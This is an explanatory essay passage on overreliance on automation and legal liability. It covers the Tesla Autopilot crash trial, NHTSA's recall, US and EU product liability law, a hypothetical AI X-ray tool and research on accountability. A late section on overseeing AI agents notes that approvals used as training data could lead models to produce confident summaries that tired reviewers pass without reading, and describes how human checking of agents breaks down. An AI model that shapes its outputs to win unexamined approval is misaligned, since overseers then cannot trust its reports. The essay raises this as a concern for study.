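On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was trying to book a flight by phone with an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student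 standing next to the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee acknowledged that he was responsible for controlling the car. But he also believed it would "avoid crashes" and help him stop, according to a passage from the judge's ruling in CleanTechnica (2025). Stempel (2025) quotes another passage, in which the judge notes McGee's testimony that he "expected Autopilot to avoid the collision".

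His experience should have taught him otherwise, at least about the stop sign. He had driven this road dozens of times, and Tesla (2025) points out in a court filing that he agreed the car had stopped at the sign only when he pressed the brake. He may still have expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle.

This looks like overreliance, since the car wrongly kept going and McGee accepted this by not braking. But his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argues that he, not Autopilot, controlled the speed for at least the last 20 seconds. If so, he was relying on a function he had overridden, perhaps without realising it. This resembles the mode confusion that the UN rule on driver assistance is meant to prevent.

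### Warnings, marketing and driver monitoring

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee settled a separate claim. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury decide whether Tesla had designed Autopilot badly or failed to warn drivers properly.

| Alleged fault | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
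| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | Tesla told drivers not to use it on roads with cross traffic, but the car let them | Only one car in 2019 restricted such a system by location, and it was a hands-free system |
| Weak driver monitoring | A sensor in the steering wheel can't tell whether the driver is watching the road | This was normal practice, and only four cars used a camera facing the driver |
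| No automatic braking | The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but didn't warn McGee or brake | No car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms |
| Poor warnings | Drivers might struggle to find the risks in the manual on the touchscreen | The warnings were clear and repeated, and McGee hadn't read them |

The plaintiffs' evidence on driver monitoring included McGee's own record. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, the car imposed a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had owned the car for only three months, but it had already imposed 23 strikeouts on him, one of them during the drive that ended in the crash. The car had detected his inattention many times, but the lock-out was too easy to undo. The current version of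 the UN rule requires a lock-out of at least 30 minutes.

An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a longer lock-out would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, because a driver this reckless might have reached for his phone in any car. The case depended heavily on this disagreement. If McGee bent down because he trusted Autopilot, a lock-out for the rest of the drive would probably have kept his eyes on the road. If he would have done it anyway, better monitoring of Autopilot users would have made no difference. McGee's testimony supports the first explanation, but he had a motive to blame the car because he had killed someone.

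The plaintiffs also used Tesla's marketing to explain why a driver might ignore the warnings. A 2016 promotional video shows a car driving with Autopilot on, and a caption states that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had spoken of "superhuman sensors" and claimed that Autopilot was safer than a human driver. Tesla replied that Musk was describing future cars and that his remarks had prejudiced the jury.

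### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and set compensatory damages at $129 million. In Florida, each party at fault generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of that amount. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending when it last updated its entry in July 2026.

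Part of the appeal concerns how to calculate the cap on punitive damages, which Florida sets at three times the compensatory damages. The judge used the full $129 million as the base, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters think the base should be Tesla's share of that amount, which would lower the cap to about $128 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from business groups, gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for $1 million in damages. The company would owe $10,000 in compensation but, under the judge's method, could face $3 million in punitive damages.

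The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Electrek, an electric vehicle site that openly criticizes Tesla's position, responds that the jury punished the company for overselling its system.

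### The recall and its review

By the time of the trial, Tesla had changed Autopilot. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The recall concerned how drivers relied on the system. According to the notice, the controls on Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla didn't accept the agency's analysis but agreed to update the software. The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks for drivers using Autosteer off major highways, and suspended Autosteer for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

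When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The agency blamed a "mismatch" between weak driver monitoring and a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. Tesla objects that this opinion came five years after McGee's crash.

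In the same month, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Updated cars were still crashing, and the agency's first tests of the new software had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In May 2024 the agency told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars.

Those 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed, because no update could prevent every crash. NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile with Autosteer on before and after the update. If the old rate would have led to 40 crashes over the same distance, the update may have halved the risk. The optional settings are easier to judge, because a safeguard can't protect anyone while it is off.

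### What meeting a standard does in US law

Tesla argued that its car met or exceeded every industry standard of its time, and that the plaintiffs couldn't name any driver-monitoring regulation it had broken. The jury could still find the design defective. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of US product liability law, a court should consider whether a product complied with safety regulations, but compliance doesn't rule out a defect. Similarly, under federal vehicle safety law, meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt anyone from liability under ordinary injury law.

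Florida uses two tests for a defective design:

- **Consumer expectations:** Was the product as safe as ordinary consumers would expect, both in its intended use and in other uses that the maker could reasonably foresee?
- **Risk and utility:** Could a reasonable alternative design have reduced the foreseeable risk, and was the product not reasonably safe without it?

Meeting an industry standard is relevant to both. Consumers are less likely to expect a feature that no car has, and the jury must consider the state of technology at the time the company made the product. Florida also presumes that a product isn't defective if it met government safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though a plaintiff can rebut this.

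Common practice is weaker evidence because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugboats' owner liable because an industry can't set its own standard of care by being slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. The same reasoning could apply to driver-facing cameras, although they were newer and more expensive than radios were in 1932.

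Compliance with standards protects companies better from punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner*, which concerned another fatal Autopilot crash, a Florida appeals court refused in 2025 to let the plaintiff seek them. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. In the Benavides case, however, Judge Bloom found that a reasonable jury could conclude that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025). The Eleventh Circuit may have to decide whether both decisions can stand.

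Makers of some medical devices have a much stronger defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI medical devices go through a lighter review, often because the maker shows that the device is similar to one already on sale, and patients can usually still sue over these.

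### The EU's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any recall. US courts, by contrast, generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove that the original design was defective.

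The directive's preamble addresses two of Tesla's main arguments. Foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A European court could still decide that searching the floor for a phone at 62 mph was unreasonable, but a manufacturer couldn't win merely by citing the manual's warnings.

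The rules on evidence also help injured people:

- **Disclosure:** If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Broken safety rules:** The court also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
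- **Complex products:** If proof remains excessively difficult for technical reasons, a claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. Disclosure matters because the manufacturer often holds the data. In the Florida case, an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. The judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations.

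The manufacturer has only a few defences. It can show that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but this usually doesn't help if the cause was software still under its control. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can limit this defence. It can also argue that the law forced it to make the product that way. A legal limit of 10% on overreliance wouldn't support that argument, because a provider would still be free to achieve 2%.

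The directive also requires a manufacturer to compensate the injured person in full when a defect and a third party's error both contributed to the harm. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from the third party. Under this rule, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would have owed the victims the whole $129 million rather than a third of it, although the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

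### A missed fracture

Suppose the X-ray tool had to meet the 10% limit described earlier, and did so in an independent test. The 49 readers accepted 35 of 588 wrong labels, or 6%. A year later, the tool labels a broken wrist "no fracture" and a radiographer accepts the label. The patient goes home, the bone heals crookedly, and she needs an operation. She could bring several claims:

| Claim against | What the patient has to show | How the passed test matters |
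|---|---|---|
| Provider, for the design (US) | A reasonable alternative design would probably have prevented her injury | Evidence of safety, but also of a known risk |
| Provider, for its warnings (US) | The provider didn't tell professionals about a risk it should have known of, and a better warning would have changed the outcome | Helps if the provider published the 6% and the test conditions |
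| Provider (EU) | The tool lacked the safety people may expect, and this caused the injury | One factor among several |
| Hospital | Its employee was negligent, or its own staffing, training or monitoring was | Helps only if working conditions resembled the test |
| Radiographer | A competent radiographer would have noticed the fracture in time to prevent the harm | Shows how others handled wrong labels |

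The provider can point out how much the tool helps overall. If readers accept 6% of its wrong labels and reject 4% of its right ones, they misread about 41 X-rays in every 1,000, compared with 140 without the tool. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but it doesn't fully answer the US design claim, which compares the tool with a better version of itself.

The passed test also shows that the harm was foreseeable. If hospitals use the tool on 100,000 X-rays a year and it is wrong on 5% of them, readers will accept about 300 wrong labels. The provider can't claim that users' over-trust was a surprise, and it has to explain why preventing more of these errors wasn't reasonable.

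The patient might propose a screen that hides the label until the radiographer has opened the X-ray. In most US civil cases, she has to show that the new screen would more likely than not have prevented the error in her case, so it has to cut the error rate by more than half. Suppose readers with the new screen accept 14 of the same 588 wrong labels. The screen then prevents 21 of the original 35 errors, so there is a 60% chance that it would have prevented hers. If readers accept 20, the chance falls to 43%, and she loses on this evidence. A US appeals court used similar arithmetic in 1995, when it asked whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects. With 49 readers for each screen, even the difference between 35 and 14 could be due to chance.

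She would have an easier case in the EU if the tool lacked a safeguard that the law required, since the court would then presume a defect. Otherwise, a court would have to decide how much safety a patient may expect. Nobody can reasonably expect a tool that is never wrong, but patients might expect a screen that doesn't encourage professionals to skip the image, even if 94% of wrong labels get caught.

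The claim against the hospital may be simpler. A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, so the patient may not have to prove anything about the software. She could also argue that the hospital itself was careless, for instance by halving the time for each X-ray after the test or ignoring poor results from planted errors. Because such results could become evidence against them, hospitals have an unfortunate reason not to measure overreliance. Many US states protect some internal reviews of medical care from disclosure in court, which reduces the problem.

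To judge the radiographer fairly, the court would need to know how visible the fracture was. An expert who already knows about the fracture will spot it easily, so it would be better to mix the X-ray with others and show it to experienced radiographers along with the wrong label. If 45 of 49 notice the fracture, the radiographer was probably careless, but if 25 miss it, it is hard to call the mistake incompetent.

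The radiographer might also argue that rejecting the tool's advice is legally risky. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues found that mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing something if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. A professional who worries about lawsuits may therefore be tempted to agree with the tool, even when it is wrong.

In many US states, the jury would then divide the damages. If the damages were $300,000 and the jury found the provider 30% responsible, the provider might owe $90,000. In the EU, the provider would owe the patient the full amount if the tool was defective, and could try to recover some of it from the hospital. Under the directive, a contract between the provider and the hospital can't reduce what the provider owes the patient, but it may affect which of them finally bears the cost.

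### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a person who had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

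One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators therefore thought the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had also had little practice at flying in such conditions.

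McGee fits this description less well. He could have prevented the crash by looking up, and nobody had given him a job that made this difficult. The jury seems to have taken that into account when it assigned him 67% of the fault. The radiographer is a better fit if the hospital allows 20 seconds per X-ray and the tool is right 95% of the time. She has the formal power to reject a label but little opportunity to find out when she should.

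The business groups that support Tesla make a serious case for holding users responsible. McGee knew that he had to watch the road and should not have needed a warning. Almost any safety feature, even a seat belt, may make a few people more reckless while protecting many others. If a company has to pay whenever someone misuses such a feature, it may leave the feature out. The groups also warn about hindsight, since a jury in 2025 had seen plenty of cars with driver-facing cameras and could easily forget how rare such cameras were in 2019.

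But Tesla had an unusually clear record of this driver's inattention, so it had more options than a car with Autopilot or a car without it. A system that gives someone 23 strikeouts could also lock that person out for a week. The innovation argument is stronger against the automatic braking claim, because no car at the time could have stopped in those conditions.

### Does accountability make people check?

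If blame makes people more careful, holding users responsible could prevent harm as well as punish it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier experiments. Compared with students who weren't held accountable, those told they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions obeyed fewer wrong prompts and missed fewer events the computer hadn't flagged.

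What people are accountable for seems to matter. A hospital might reduce automation bias if it reviews radiographers' accuracy rather than only how many X-rays they read. In an earlier experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors. The experimenters tested only 25 pilots, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Professionals may also feel accountable already, which would leave less room for improvement.

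A lawsuit years later is a weaker incentive than an interview after the task. McGee looked away from the road even though he was risking his own life. Accountability also works only if people have the time and information to check properly. These experiments support regular, fair reviews of users' decisions more than large damages awards against them.

### Who checks the work of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, are harder to check than a label on an X-ray. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the work of checking agents now falls almost entirely on users. Companies tell users to check outputs for mistakes but rarely give them adequate means to do it. A user may have to approve dozens of actions, follow the agent's plan and foresee side effects while trying to finish the original job. Many start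 approving requests without reading them. Some experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

Approvals can also become training data. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading the details, and a developer treats those approvals as a sign of success, the next version may produce more summaries of that kind, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential problem and have not measured it.

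They want developers and deployers to share the work:

| Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Require explicit verification before risky actions | Schedule breaks and rotate staff |
| Group related actions so that users can review them together | Let people practise the task without AI |
| Let users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Remove targets that reward fast approval |
| Check properties automatically where no judgement is necessary | Choose reviewers who don't benefit from an approval |

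Deployers could also track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. This may reveal inattention, but it is also workplace surveillance, and people who know about it could wait longer before clicking.

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", but the evidence for lasting harm is weaker than that. The colonoscopy studies described earlier disagree about loss of skill, and much of the evidence on agents comes from programmers' own reports. Critics may also say that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge the results of a search engine but have to authorise the actions of an agent. This difference is a good reason to give users better support now, whether or not their skills decline.

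*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that even when agents ask for approval less often, somebody still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, check the result and repair any damage. In a dispute, the organisation also needs records of what happened. Fewer approval requests may therefore shift the work to other people rather than remove it. It seems sensible to focus people's attention on actions that are uncertain, hard to reverse or likely to affect others.

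*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, reaches a similar conclusion about responsibility. The committee objects that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources and know less about the risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Its recommendations aren't law. There are 20 of them, including duties of due diligence for developers as well as deployers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

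For the X-ray tool, the committee's principle would divide responsibility by type of failure. The provider is best placed to improve a misleading screen, the hospital can give radiographers more time, and a radiographer can open the image. The principle is less helpful when two parties could have prevented the same error, as Tesla and McGee probably could have.

The committee also says that a person's presence isn't enough to make an automated decision fair. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system. He adds that they need the authority and time to act on that view. Crick is a government scientific adviser but wrote in a personal capacity.

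Like the EU law in the SCHUFA case, UK data protection law has special rules for significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", as the law firm Stevens & Bolton explains. Having a clerk sign every loan refusal that a system recommends may not be enough for a bank to avoid those rules.

A regulator could test the clerks' independence by giving them 100 old applications that the system had wrongly recommended refusing, and giving a similar group the same applications without the recommendation. If the first group refuses 90 and the second refuses 30, the clerks are mostly following the system. If both groups refuse about 30, the recommendation has little influence on their errors. The bank would still need a way to correct those 30 wrong refusals, and the applicants would need to know that they could challenge the decision.
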